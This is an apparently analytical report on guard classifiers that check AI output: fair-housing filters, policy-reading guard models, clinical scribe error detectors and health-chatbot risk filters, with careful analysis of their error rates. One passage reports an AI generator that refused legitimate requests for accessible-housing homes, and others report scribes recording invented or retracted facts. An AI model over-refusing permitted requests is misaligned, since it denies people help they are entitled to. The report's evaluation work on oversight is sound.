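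Perfect precision on a test with 50 lawful queries is also limited evidence of a low false positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 5.8% of lawful queries would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 50 (0.942^50), so the test cannot rule out rates up to about that level. If 1% of live queries were violations, a guard with that false positive rate and a recall of 0.84 would have a precision of only 13%.

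Zillow considers catching violations more important than avoiding wrong blocks, yet the classifier missed eight violations and blocked no lawful queries. This suggests that its threshold of 0.5 was too high, since under the rule given earlier, the threshold should be lower when a miss does more harm than a wrong block. Bagalkotkar and colleagues report results only for 0.5. They also tested the classifier only on queries, so its error rates as an output filter are unknown.

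A guard that reads one conversation at a time can't detect some kinds of steering. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) points out that the Fair Housing Act covers implicit and unsolicited steering. Suppose a chatbot guesses customers' ethnicity from their names and recommends different areas to different groups. Each answer could be an ordinary list of neighbourhoods, and the discrimination would appear only when someone compared the answers given to otherwise similar customers.

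### The guard in service

Before training the classifier, Zillow tried two simpler methods. One was to instruct the generator to refuse questions that referred to protected groups. This caught clear violations, but the generator also refused to help someone looking for homes with accessible features.

The other was a stop list, which blocks any text containing a listed phrase. A stop list gives the same result every time, which is useful for the most offensive phrases, but it ignores context. Listing "Indian" would block questions about Indian Wells, a city in California. A stop list is better suited to unambiguous phrases such as "do not accept Section 8" (Section 8 is a federal rent voucher).

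The system Zillow was testing internally in January 2024 combined all three methods. The generator's prompt included the fair housing instructions, and a separate service ran the stop list and the classifier. This service checked the user's message before the generator received it, and the answer before the user saw it. If it flagged the answer, the user got a fixed message instead.

Zillow released the classifier as open-source software in May 2024 (Inman, *Zillow launches AI tool to stop fair housing discrimination*, 2024). Developers who use it choose what happens when it detects a violation, according to Zillow's *Breaking new ground in generative AI*. Nicholas Stevens, a Zillow vice president, told Congress in December 2025 that 15 property platforms, universities and other groups were using it (*Written Testimony of Nicholas Stevens*, 2025).

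Zillow also uses the classifier in its app inside ChatGPT. If the classifier flags a request, ChatGPT explains the problem and suggests a lawful way to rephrase it. If it flags ChatGPT's description of a neighbourhood, Zillow removes the description. According to Zillow (2026), the company's own chatbot, which it opened to a limited group in March 2026, uses the classifier to check both questions and answers. None of these accounts gives error rates for live traffic.

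In 2024 Zillow planned to improve the guard with user feedback and regular human review of sampled conversations. Users are more likely to report a lawful question the guard refused than an unlawful answer they wanted, so finding missed violations depends more on the sampled review. Reviewers can correct some errors immediately by editing the stop list. They can also add borderline examples, where the classifier is least certain, to its training data.

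The published accounts don't make clear whether user flags ever became training labels. For the ChatGPT app, Zillow says that its staff write test queries, review failures and spot-check outputs, and that it regularly adjusts thresholds and retrains its safeguards.

### How Uber reviews changes to its guard

Uber has published a more detailed account of how people review a guard's errors. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that keeps the company's customer-facing assistants to their intended tasks. For example, it stops a ride-booking assistant from giving medical advice. A general language model reads the message to be checked and descriptions of what the assistant may and may not do, then outputs one token, allow or block.

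The team also tested a fine-tuned classifier, which performed well on assistants in its training data but worse on new ones. It needed retraining when an assistant's duties changed. They therefore chose the general model, which they could adapt by editing the descriptions.

To find errors in production, the team has a stronger model judge conversations without seeing the guard's decision. Reviewers then examine the cases where the two disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, since both could be wrong. Another program groups the errors and proposes new wording for the descriptions. A proposed change has to pass tests on cases that did not prompt it, and a person has to approve it. The new version first runs on live traffic without blocking anything, then gradually takes over. Reviewers' flags lead to changes in the written rule, whereas Zillow planned to use flags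 as training examples.

On the team's benchmark, the best version wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and let through 4.7% of those it should have blocked. Pal and colleagues report that these rates were below 1% and 2%, respectively, in production. The benchmark may overstate the guard's accuracy, because its labels follow the same description of permitted requests that the guard is given.

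On the benchmark, the guard caught 87.2% of attacks but just 14.5% of out-of-scope requests when it had only a list of what is forbidden. With a list of permitted requests instead, it caught 83.3% of out-of-scope requests, and 93.5% after the team refined the wording. Using both lists raised the share of wrongly blocked messages from 3.6% to 8.2%. Housing law is harder to express as a list of permitted requests because it prohibits particular kinds of discrimination and leaves buyers free to ask about almost anything else.

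### Guards that read the rule

Uber's guard needs no flagged answers for training because it reads a written policy each time it checks a message. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer gives the model a policy and a text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples without being given it.

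As with Llama Guard, a developer can change the rule without retraining the model. A housing company could give the guard a different policy for each state, whereas FairHome combines federal, state and local protections in one set of labels. Developers can also share policies. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A classifier trained on one policy can fail badly under another. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), an image guard was trained on the policy at one extreme of a five-level scale. It labelled everything safe and scored 0% on the other four policies.

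The policy-reading model does not have to be very large. *CoPE* (2025) describes one with nine billion parameters that matched GPT-4o on a hate-speech test, with an F1 of 84%, even though the test's policy differed from those in the model's training data.

A guard trained for one use often still has an advantage when the rule is fixed and good training data exist. OpenAI acknowledges in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform its models. FairHome is large enough to fit that description, though augmentation produced some of its examples.

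Mazza and Levi (2026) compared the two approaches directly on four custom policies in *BARRED*. For each policy, they trained a separate guard on borderline cases written by a language model. A panel of models debated the label of each case, and Mazza and Levi revised or discarded cases the panel could not agree on. The table shows accuracy on tests built from human-curated examples.

| Guard | Repeated messages | Employee privacy | Research plans | Health compliance |
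|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained for each policy | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| Qwen 3B, trained for each policy | 92% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |

The trained GPT-4.1-nano beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b by 6 to 14 percentage points. The trained Qwen model did at least as well as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on every policy, though it has only three billion parameters to the larger model's 20 billion. GPT-5-mini was within two points of the best trained guard on three policies but 16 points behind on health compliance. Each test had only 112 to 200 examples, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Mazza and Levi also work for Plurai, which developed the training method.

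The quality of the training data also matters. For JPMorgan's off-topic guard, Lakara and colleagues repeatedly revised the prompt that produced the unsafe examples. In each round, a second model tried to tell the artificial queries from real ones, and the team used its reasons to make the next batch more realistic. When they trained the same guard on examples from a single round, its macro F1 was 0.45 instead of 0.66, which erased its lead over GPT-5.2.

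Guards that read a policy have more trouble when many rules interact. *DynaGuard* describes an eight-billion-parameter guard trained on 40,000 examples with custom policies and another 40,000 from safety datasets. Its F1 on a test of unfamiliar custom policies was 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. The researchers had GPT-4o label the training conversations one rule at a time, because general models are most accurate that way.

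Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, measured how much interactions between rules affect models' accuracy. They gave models a conversation and a policy and asked which rules the conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules, GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases. With about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions, it did so in 35.3%. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 38.6% to 2.0%. When it judged each rule separately, with the relevant context already organised, it scored 46.5% on the independent rules and 42.3% on the interacting ones.

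This is a harsher test than most guards face. A typical conversation broke about six rules, and a guard that found only five of them would still block the answer. But the types of error are relevant to fair housing because it also has exceptions, such as the one for communities of people over 55. Zhang and colleagues found that models often reacted to a single phrase that resembled an exception and ignored context showing that the exception did not apply. Models also matched keywords without checking who had made a claim or whether it was negated, much as a stop list does.

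One alternative is to convert the policy into a program in advance. *PolicyGuard* (2026) does this for contract review. A language model helps interpret the contract, but a logic solver, a program that applies formal rules, makes the final decision. *PolicyGuard*'s F1 for detecting violations was 30.8 points higher than the best prompting-only method's.

Processing a policy with every message also takes computing power, but reusing earlier results can reduce the amount needed. In Uber's system, about 93% of the guard's input is the same from one request to the next, so the system stores the results for that part. In tests at up to 50 requests a second, nine in ten calls to the guard took no more than about 61 milliseconds. OpenAI combines the two kinds of guard for some risks, such as self-harm. A small, fast classifier with high recall first selects text that may be relevant, and a larger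 model then checks that text against the policy.

None of these comparisons used housing questions, so it remains unclear whether a current policy-reading model would beat Zillow's classifier. Although such a model can use a written policy in place of training labels, legal experts would still need to label test examples to measure how often it misapplies the policy.

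## Clinical notes and patient messages: checking drafts against the record

A guard for medical records has to compare a draft with evidence, rather than with a rule as a housing guard does. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, a system that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to check and sign. The draft is correct if the conversation and the patient's existing record support it. The guard needs both the draft and this evidence as input, because the same sentence can be right in one patient's note and dangerous in another's.

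### How well the evidence supports a claim

Abridge is an American company that makes an AI scribe. Its August 2025 white paper, *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, gives the company's guidelines for grading each factual claim in a draft note. The first grading scale has five levels.

| Level of support | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | The claim matches the transcript, with no assumptions |
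| Reasonable inference | Nobody stated it, but most clinicians would confidently infer it |
| Questionable inference | It is plausible, but so are other readings, and most clinicians would not be confident |
| Unmentioned | The transcript neither covers the claim nor gives grounds to infer it |
| Contradiction | The claim conflicts with the transcript |

In Abridge's example of a reasonable inference, the draft mentions diabetes although nobody used the word. The conversation covered continuing the patient's metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, and monitoring HbA1c, a blood test for average sugar levels. Metformin alone would be weaker evidence, because doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome. If the draft says the patient denies chest pain but the patient reported it, that is a contradiction.

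The second scale grades the severity of any claim that lacks direct support. An error is major if most clinicians would expect it to harm the patient's care or would see a real chance of substantial harm. It is moderate if some harm is plausible but substantial harm is unlikely, and minimal if it would make little or no difference. A slightly wrong dose can be worse than an absurd one because the doctor is less likely to notice it.

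The scales are independent, so a claim with no support may still be harmless. Severity corresponds to the harm from a miss in the threshold rule given earlier, but Abridge does not say whether its system uses severity to set thresholds.

### Detecting and correcting a claim

Abridge's guard checks the first draft before the doctor sees it. A language model trained for this task assesses how well the evidence supports each claim and writes out its reasons. A second automated system then reads each claim the model flagged as unsupported, along with those reasons, the transcript and the patient's record. It can correct the claim, delete it, or leave it unchanged if it judges the flag to be a false alarm.

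In the white paper's example, a patient asked about medication for depression first answers "Prozac I think" and moments later changes this to Lexapro. The draft records two years on Prozac. A program that only searched the transcript for the drug's name would find it and pass the claim. The detector flags the claim with the explanation that the patient later corrected the name, and the second system replaces Prozac with Lexapro. Both drugs are common antidepressants, so a doctor skimming the note could easily miss the mistake.

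The detector learned from more than 50,000 examples. Some came from public datasets on unsupported claims in general text, and others were medical examples that combined transcripts, patient records and notes. The white paper says that experience with real clinical applications, including feedback, informed these examples, but it does not say how many began as a doctor's complaint or who labelled each one. Board-certified physicians spent over a thousand hours on annotation and validation for the whole system.

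In a later account of its evaluation methods, Abridge says that it collects star ratings and error reports from clinicians using its product, and studies their edits to drafts. The people flagging errors are therefore both users and domain experts. An edit shows which words a doctor changed but not why, since the doctor may have rewritten an accurate sentence for style or added something that nobody said aloud. Abridge splits the feedback into single points and sorts them into more than 50 categories of error.

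One use for such feedback is to write better guidelines. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), from the University of Chicago and Abridge, turned users' comments into a checklist that a language model can apply to a note. The checklist predicted human ratings better than a baseline checklist in offline tests with data from more than 21,000 encounters. This method is closer to Uber's practice of revising a written policy than to training a classifier on the flags.

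### What the 97% figure leaves out

Abridge tested its system on an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic encounters, which included claims the company altered to make them unsupported to varying degrees. The system caught 97% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-4o caught 82%.

The company published no false positive rate, so readers cannot tell how good the detector is. A detector that flagged every claim would catch every unsupported one. If 5% of claims in first drafts are unsupported, the company's detector catches about 49 of the 50 unsupported claims in every 1,000. If it also flags 5% of the 950 good claims, it raises about 48 false alarms, and about half of its flags are wrong. At a false positive rate of 1%, it raises about 10 false alarms, and about five in six flags are right.

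The second system may dismiss many of the false alarms, but it may also dismiss real errors. If it wrongly cleared one in ten of the errors the detector caught, the share of errors still flagged would fall from 97% to 87%. Abridge does not report how often the second system dismisses real errors, how often it upholds false alarms, or how often its corrections are right.

The comparison with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is also out of date. *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5* (Asawa, Sanders and Gupta, April 2026) describes Abridge's tests of GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.2, mainly on answering doctors' medical questions. It gives no new figures for detecting unsupported claims, so it is unknown whether the specialised detector still has an advantage.

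Independent researchers have examined scribes' notes, though not Abridge's detector by name. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one error confirmed in a strict review by two language models. Some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination, which cannot have taken place. In one consultation, the clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, but two of the three products recorded it as given. This is the same kind of mistake as in the Prozac example, and it reached the finished note.

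The scribes had no access to a patient record. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record would probably have prevented, 24.8% of the notes had errors.

### When an inference becomes an error

Disagreement over whether reasonable inferences count as errors can change a measured error rate more than any improvement in the scribe. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes from 100 consultations in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. Their first checker was a language model told to flag anything nobody had explicitly stated. It flagged 35.2% of claims, while human annotators flagged 10.4%.

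Even if the literal checker caught every claim that the annotators rejected, it must also have flagged about 28% of the claims they accepted. These false positives would include the diagnosis of diabetes in Abridge's example and the generic name of a drug that the patient had called by its brand name.

The team then told the checker to accept paraphrases and inferences that a trained clinician would make, and let it look up terms in medical reference databases, which link brand names to generic ones and symptoms to diagnoses. The share of flagged claims fell to 9.1%, close to the human rate, but two checkers can flag the same share of claims and still disagree about which ones are wrong. The team changed the instructions and added the databases at the same time, so the result doesn't show which helped.

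Fox and colleagues measured the effect of the instructions alone by giving one model the same 1,295 suspected errors twice. When they told it to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to do so, it confirmed 9.3%. Under a more lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0%. Guards trained on these two sets of verdicts would be very different, even though the notes and the reviewing model were identical. Abridge's five levels help because they record inferences separately from inventions, so a company can decide later which levels to treat as errors.

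### Facts that are missing from the note

A detector that grades each claim in a draft will miss facts the draft leaves out. Omitting a penicillin allergy can be as dangerous as inventing one. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in earlier audits by human reviewers, though only 23% in the stricter count by Fox and colleagues.

In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find omissions. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and asked eight differently designed checkers to score both notes. When the error was an added or altered statement, the checkers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several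 answers did not help much.

Changing the task did improve detection. The team had a model first list the facts established in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note, which replaced a vague question about whether anything was missing with specific ones. Checking each fact separately caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Doing everything in a single request caught 36.9% but wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, and neither could handle cases where the original statement of a fact was gone but the note repeated it under another heading.

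Automatic deletion can create omissions. If Abridge's second system wrongly flags a true claim and deletes it, the doctor gets a note with no sign that anything is missing.

### Checking draft replies to patients

Patients also send written questions through hospital websites, and some hospitals have a language model draft the replies. A clinician edits or replaces the draft, whereas the health assistants in the next section answer patients directly. A good reply must match the record, answer the question, say when to seek urgent care, and follow the clinic's own procedures.

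*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) classifies the errors in these drafts, using messages from Stanford Health Care. Physicians and researchers began with a list of 37 types of error. The team then gave OpenAI's o3-mini 1,000 cases, each containing a patient's message, the AI-written draft and the reply the clinician sent. o3-mini labelled the errors in each draft and proposed new types when none on the list fitted, which added 13. A physician merged duplicates, split broad types and worked through another 100 messages by hand. The final list had 59 types in five domains, such as clinical reasoning and privacy.

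The team used the clinicians' replies as detailed corrections only when writing the list of error types. The guard is a general language model that works from instructions and was not fine-tuned on the labelled errors. It first reads the patient's message, the draft and information from the patient's record, then decides whether the draft contains an error and explains why. If it finds one, it then receives the full list of error types and chooses those that apply, with a confidence score for each.

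Chen and colleagues then gave the guard examples of how clinicians had handled similar messages. They converted more than 220,000 archived messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For each new message, the system searched only past messages to the same physician, department and specialty. It ranked them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and gave the guard up to five of them with the clinicians' replies. In a sample of 56 searches, a physician found about 86% of the results helpful.

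A physician also labelled the errors in 100 drafts without using retrieval. The table compares both versions of the guard against these labels.

| Result on 100 drafts | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged (the physician flagged 57) | 43 | 36 |
| Exactly the same error types as the physician | 33% | 50% |
| Precision for individual error types | 23% | 44% |
| Recall for individual error types | 29% | 58% |

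Retrieval improved both precision and recall, which moving a threshold normally cannot do. It gave the guard new information about what clinicians in that department consider an adequate reply. The guard was still far from reliable, since it flagged 36 drafts and therefore missed at least 21 of the 57 in which the physician found an error.

The agreement figure also makes the guard look better than it is, because it includes drafts in which neither the guard nor the physician found an error. The physician found none in 43 drafts, so a guard that never flagged anything would have reached 43% agreement. That is higher than the guard without past replies and only seven points lower than the one with them. A single physician labeled the drafts, and the team chose the sample so that about half had automatic flags, which makes errors look more common than they are in ordinary traffic.

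The guard often flagged clear instructions as ambiguous and missed violations of the clinic's procedures. Staff may know these procedures without writing them down, and the past replies only sometimes showed them.

The clinicians' own choices would have made poor labels. In a larger set of 1,570 messages, they used 132 of the drafts, or 8%, while the guard found errors in about 20% of all drafts. Treating every discarded draft as bad would therefore label many apparently sound drafts as errors. Used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for discarded drafts. But some errors, such as failing to refer an urgent problem or leaving out advice on when to seek help, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in used drafts than in discarded ones. Clinicians seem to have rejected drafts with the wrong patient's name more readily than drafts that lacked a warning.

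### Retrieval in place of retraining

Fine-tuning stores what a model learns from past examples in its parameters. With retrieval, the examples stay in an archive and the guard looks up the relevant ones as needed. If a clinic changes how it handles prescription renewals, staff can add new replies to the archive and remove the old ones, and the guard can use the new replies with the next message. A new department can start with its own past replies, even if it has far too few to train a classifier. Reviewers can also investigate a strange verdict by reading the examples the guard retrieved.

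Retrieval is therefore another possible use for flagged answers. An organisation could store each flagged answer with the expert's correction and add both to the guard model's input when it checks a similar answer. Chen and colleagues did not test this, because their archive contained ordinary replies from clinicians, which nobody had marked as good or bad.

If a department's doctors tend to forget a warning, an archive of their past replies may also make its absence look normal. Retrieved examples can shift the guard's standards in less important ways too. With past replies, a larger share of the guard's flags were for drafts that were too short or lacked empathy, which may reflect how the clinicians at Stanford write. Retrieval helps little when a patient asks about something new. It also requires the hospital to keep patients' messages available to the guard, and each check takes more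 computation because the model has more text to process.

### Blocking, correcting or sending to review

Blocking a whole clinical note because of one doubtful sentence discards the rest of the note too. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared blocking with flagging on five kinds of medical summary. Their system asks a language model five times whether the source supports each sentence, averages the answers into a score, and flags sentences that score at or below a threshold.

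To set the threshold, the team used n documents with labelled errors. For each possible threshold, they counted k, the number of documents in which at least one unsupported sentence escaped the flags. They chose the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable risk. With 350 documents and α = 0.15, at most 51 may contain a missed sentence. For new documents of the same kind, the average chance of a missed sentence is then no more than 15%. Unlike the cost-based threshold described earlier, this one does not need the scores to be calibrated probabilities. The guarantee depends on the labels, though, which came mostly from GPT-5, and distribution shift can break it.

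At this level of risk, blocking whole summaries would have rejected between 28% and 84% of them, including many in which every sentence was supported. Flagging kept every summary and marked 8% to 24% of the sentences. Judging from the published rates, only about a fifth to a half of the flagged sentences were unsupported, so automatically deleting them all would have removed a lot of accurate text.

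Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, describes a guard for the notes that AI systems store about past conversations. It flags rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, such as when "someone said Alice was promoted" becomes a plain statement that Alice was promoted. Its precision was 0.73, so about one flag in four was a false alarm. Because of this, Kwon also recommends review rather than blocking as the default.

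That advice depends on the cost of review as well as on precision. Let p now be the precision of the flags and C_review the cost of having a person check one, and assume the person always decides correctly. Review then has the lowest expected cost when C_review is below both expected costs from the earlier threshold rule, (1 − p) × C_block for blocking and p × C_miss for delivering the text. At a precision of 0.73, review is better than blocking if a check costs less than 27% of what a wrong block costs.

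Kwon's figure is probably too high for many uses, because Kwon measured it on the same texts used to tune the guard. On notes drawn from business emails, which Kwon labelled without seeing the guard's output, precision was 0.34. Of the 29 bad notes in that set, 27 contained invented or wrongly inferred claims, and only two had lost the kind of qualification that the guard is meant to detect. At this precision, reviewing flagged notes is better than blocking them, even if a check is up to 66% as burdensome as a wrong block.

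Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews, about half of them with the system's flags, which marked sentences that seemed unsupported and source facts that the summary seemed to have left out. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without flags, while the clinicians or the flags found 79.0% when flags were shown. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. However, the clinicians edited flagged and unflagged unsupported sentences at similar rates, so there is no evidence that the flags led them to fix more false statements. For long documents, the system also had to highlight 62% to 72% of the source sentences to reach its target for omissions, so the reviewer still had to read most of the source.

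Automatic correction saves the doctor this work and keeps the rest of the note, but it hides the guard's mistakes. Abridge has the clinician review every note before it enters the record and links the text to the supporting evidence. Those links help the clinician check claims that are still in the note, but not notice a claim that the guard wrongly deleted. Correction is therefore better suited to cases like Lexapro, where the transcript contains a clear replacement, than to cases where the evidence is ambiguous and only the doctor knows what was meant.

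Someone has to check the guard's decisions, whichever action a company chooses. Headway, which makes a scribe for mental health providers, sends human auditors every note that a provider flagged, every note that its automated checker marked as failing, and a random sample of all notes. The auditors record the checker's false alarms and the errors it missed.

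## Risk classifiers in health chatbots: false alarms and how they were reduced

A health chatbot replies to patients directly, so no clinician can correct a bad answer before the patient reads it. Developers therefore often add a guard that looks for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide, and responds by showing a crisis hotline or bringing in a staff member. Several of these guards did well on their developers' own tests but much worse on other text. A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the text a guard was trained on and the text it processes in use.

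### A self-harm classifier trained on Reddit posts

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a self-harm classifier from IBM, where both worked at the time. They used 80% of a set of 40,000 Reddit posts for training. The posts were labelled by forum rather than by content, so those from SuicideWatch counted as self-harm and those from a forum for teenagers counted as harmless.

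The classifier did well on unseen Reddit posts. Zhang and Ren then tested it on 20,000 prompts and responses from IBM's internal logs of people using language models. Five annotators had labelled the logs, and the team kept only items on which all five agreed. This removed the ambiguous cases and probably made the test easier. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages, which fit 89 self-harm items and 19,911 harmless ones.

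| Classifier and test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Self-harm items missed, of 89 | Harmless items flagged, of 19,911 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on Reddit posts | 96.0% | 1.77% | 98.1% | – | – |
| Original, on the logs | 36.0% | 0.37% | 30.2% | 57 | 74 |
| Retrained with three classes, on the logs | 93.3% | 0.09% | 82.2% | 6 | 18 |
| Retrained with two classes, on the logs | 95.5% | 0.14% | 75.2% | 4 | 28 |

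Zhang and Ren call such guards almost unusable in service because of false refusals. The original classifier flagged a smaller share of harmless text in the logs than on Reddit, but about seven in ten of its flags were wrong, and it missed nearly two-thirds of the real cases.

The base rate explains the false alarms. About half of the Reddit posts were about self-harm, compared with 0.45% of the logs. If the classifier had kept its error rates from Reddit, its precision on the logs would have been even lower, at about 20%. But the base rate can't explain the missed cases, because recall depends only on the text about self-harm. A fall in recall means that this text differs between Reddit and the logs.

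One change was that a machine had written much of the text. To measure the effect, Zhang and Ren had a small language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the classifier on the results. Recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%, so machine wording caused misses more than false alarms. However, some of the misses may reflect lost content, since in one published example the model dropped several lines about the writer's loneliness.

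The range of topics had also changed. The classifier's only training examples of harmless text were teenagers' posts, so it had none about programming, business documents or the many other things people ask language models about.

### Training on the guard's own false alarms

To fix the classifier, Zhang and Ren ran it on more of the logs and had people check everything it flagged. They removed duplicates from the false alarms and added a varied selection to the training data as a third class called "neutral". The deployed system treats both "neutral" and "harmless" as not self-harm. The team also trained a two-class version in which the false alarms replaced the teenagers' posts.

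Both versions raised fewer false alarms. They also caught far more self-harm, even though the new examples were all harmless. Zhang and Ren do not explain this. The original classifier may have partly learned to tell one Reddit forum from another, and the more varied harmless examples may have made it rely on signs of self-harm instead.

The two-class version missed two fewer self-harm items than the three-class version and raised ten more false alarms. The two-class version is the better choice if one miss does more harm than five false alarms, though a difference of two items could easily be due to chance.

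The three-class version cut the false positive rate from 1.15% to 0.18% on a separate set of 6,000 model answers, which is closer to an output filter's task. Precision rose from 13% to 35%, but the set contained very few self-harm answers. Zhang and Ren do not say whether they excluded the 20,000 test items from the pool that supplied the new training examples. If the two overlapped, the improvement on the logs is overstated.

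This remedy suits a new guard model because false alarms are easy to collect. Reviewers can find them by checking only the answers the guard flags, whereas to find its misses they would have to search everything it passed.

### When shift produces false alarms

New text mainly caused misses in the IBM case, but it mainly caused false alarms for a filter from Verily, an American health technology company. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter, a language model instructed to detect mental health crises in users' messages. On 1,800 simulated messages that the team created, it caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages. On 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset, it still caught 98.2% of the crises but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the other messages.

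The harmless messages in Verily's own dataset were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, which are easy to tell from a crisis. Nelson and colleagues estimate that if 2% of messages were crises, about 72% of the filter's flags would be correct at the error rates from Verily's data, and about 12% at the error rates from the NVIDIA data. They conclude that the filter should screen messages for human reviewers and not act alone.

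### MindGuard: labels from psychologists

People in therapy often talk about death, violence and despair without being in danger. A guard that reacts to these topics will therefore interrupt many ordinary conversations. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, describe a guard from the digital health company Sword Health that looks for signs of present danger. With clinical psychologists, the team defined three categories:

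- **Safe:** no sign of imminent risk. This includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma, and figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work".
- **Self-harm:** signs that the user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, including indirect ones.
- **Harm to others:** threats against identifiable people, or possible abuse or neglect of a dependant.

The two unsafe categories are separate because clinicians have different duties in each. A patient at risk of suicide needs a safety plan, while a credible threat against someone else may require the clinician to protect that person or report the threat. Sword Health's *MindGuard* gives the example "She pushes me, so I push her back", which contains no obvious warning word but could be a sign of elder abuse.

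To build a test set, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot. Three other psychologists then labelled each user message by majority vote, seeing the earlier conversation but not the chatbot's next reply. The set has 1,134 messages from 67 conversations. The psychologists labelled 3.7% of the messages, or about 42, unsafe.

### What 94.4% agreement means

All three psychologists chose the same label for 94.4% of the messages, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly every message was safe. If each psychologist had marked a random 3.7% of messages unsafe, all three would still have agreed on about 89% of them.

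Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance and, like Fleiss' kappa, runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed rate of disagreement between pairs of annotators and D_e is the rate expected by chance. When two psychologists outvote the third, two of the three possible pairs disagree. The 5.6% of messages without unanimous agreement therefore correspond to a D_o of about 3.73%. The published alpha of 0.57 implies that D_e was about 8.68%, since 1 − 3.73/8.68 = 0.57. In other words, the psychologists disagreed a little less than half as often as they would have by chance.

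The three annotators disagreed on about 64 messages, more than the 42 that the majority marked unsafe. Judging from the published figures, all three probably agreed on only a little over half of those 42. If Farinhas and colleagues had kept only unanimous labels, as Zhang and Ren did, they would have lost many of the unsafe messages, and their guard would probably have looked more accurate.

Agreement also depends on how hard the examples are. Two clinicians who labelled Verily's simulated messages reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.99 (kappa is another measure of agreement corrected for chance), but about 91% of the crisis messages in that set stated the danger explicitly. The lower agreement on MindGuard's conversations may therefore reflect realistic, ambiguous cases more than careless annotation. If a guard's label differs from the majority's on a message that split the experts, the guard isn't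 clearly wrong.

### How MindGuard compares with general guards

The psychologists labelled only the test set. For training, the team had language models play both patient and therapist in about 300 scenarios written with clinical experts. GLM-4.6, which played the patients, also labelled the patients' messages. The team then used the resulting 5,812 messages to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose guard model.

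To compare the guards fairly, the team set each guard's threshold to catch 90% of unsafe messages, then measured how many safe ones it flagged. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Guard | False positive rate at 90% recall | Safe messages flagged, of 1,092 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard, 8 billion parameters | 3.1% | 34 | 53% |
| MindGuard, 4 billion | 4.1% | 45 | 46% |
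| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 6.6% | 72 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 8.4% | 92 | 29% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict setting | 15.0% | 164 | 19% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 82.2% | 898 | 4% |

The larger MindGuard raised about half as many false alarms as the best general guard. Fine-tuning also cut the false positive rate of the Qwen3Guard model from 15.0% to 3.1%, although that comparison is somewhat unfair because Qwen3Guard used its own categories. With only 42 unsafe messages, each one changes recall by more than two percentage points, so small differences between guards may be due to chance. Precision would probably be lower with real users, because the psychologists deliberately played high-risk patients.

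MindGuard screens users' messages, not the chatbot's answers. When it flags a message, the system sends the chatbot a hidden instruction to respond to the risk, for example by offering crisis resources. In simulated conversations where a patient gradually revealed a crisis, a chatbot based on the GLM-4.6 model failed to respond safely 25.1% of the time without a guard and 7.6% of the time with the smaller MindGuard model.

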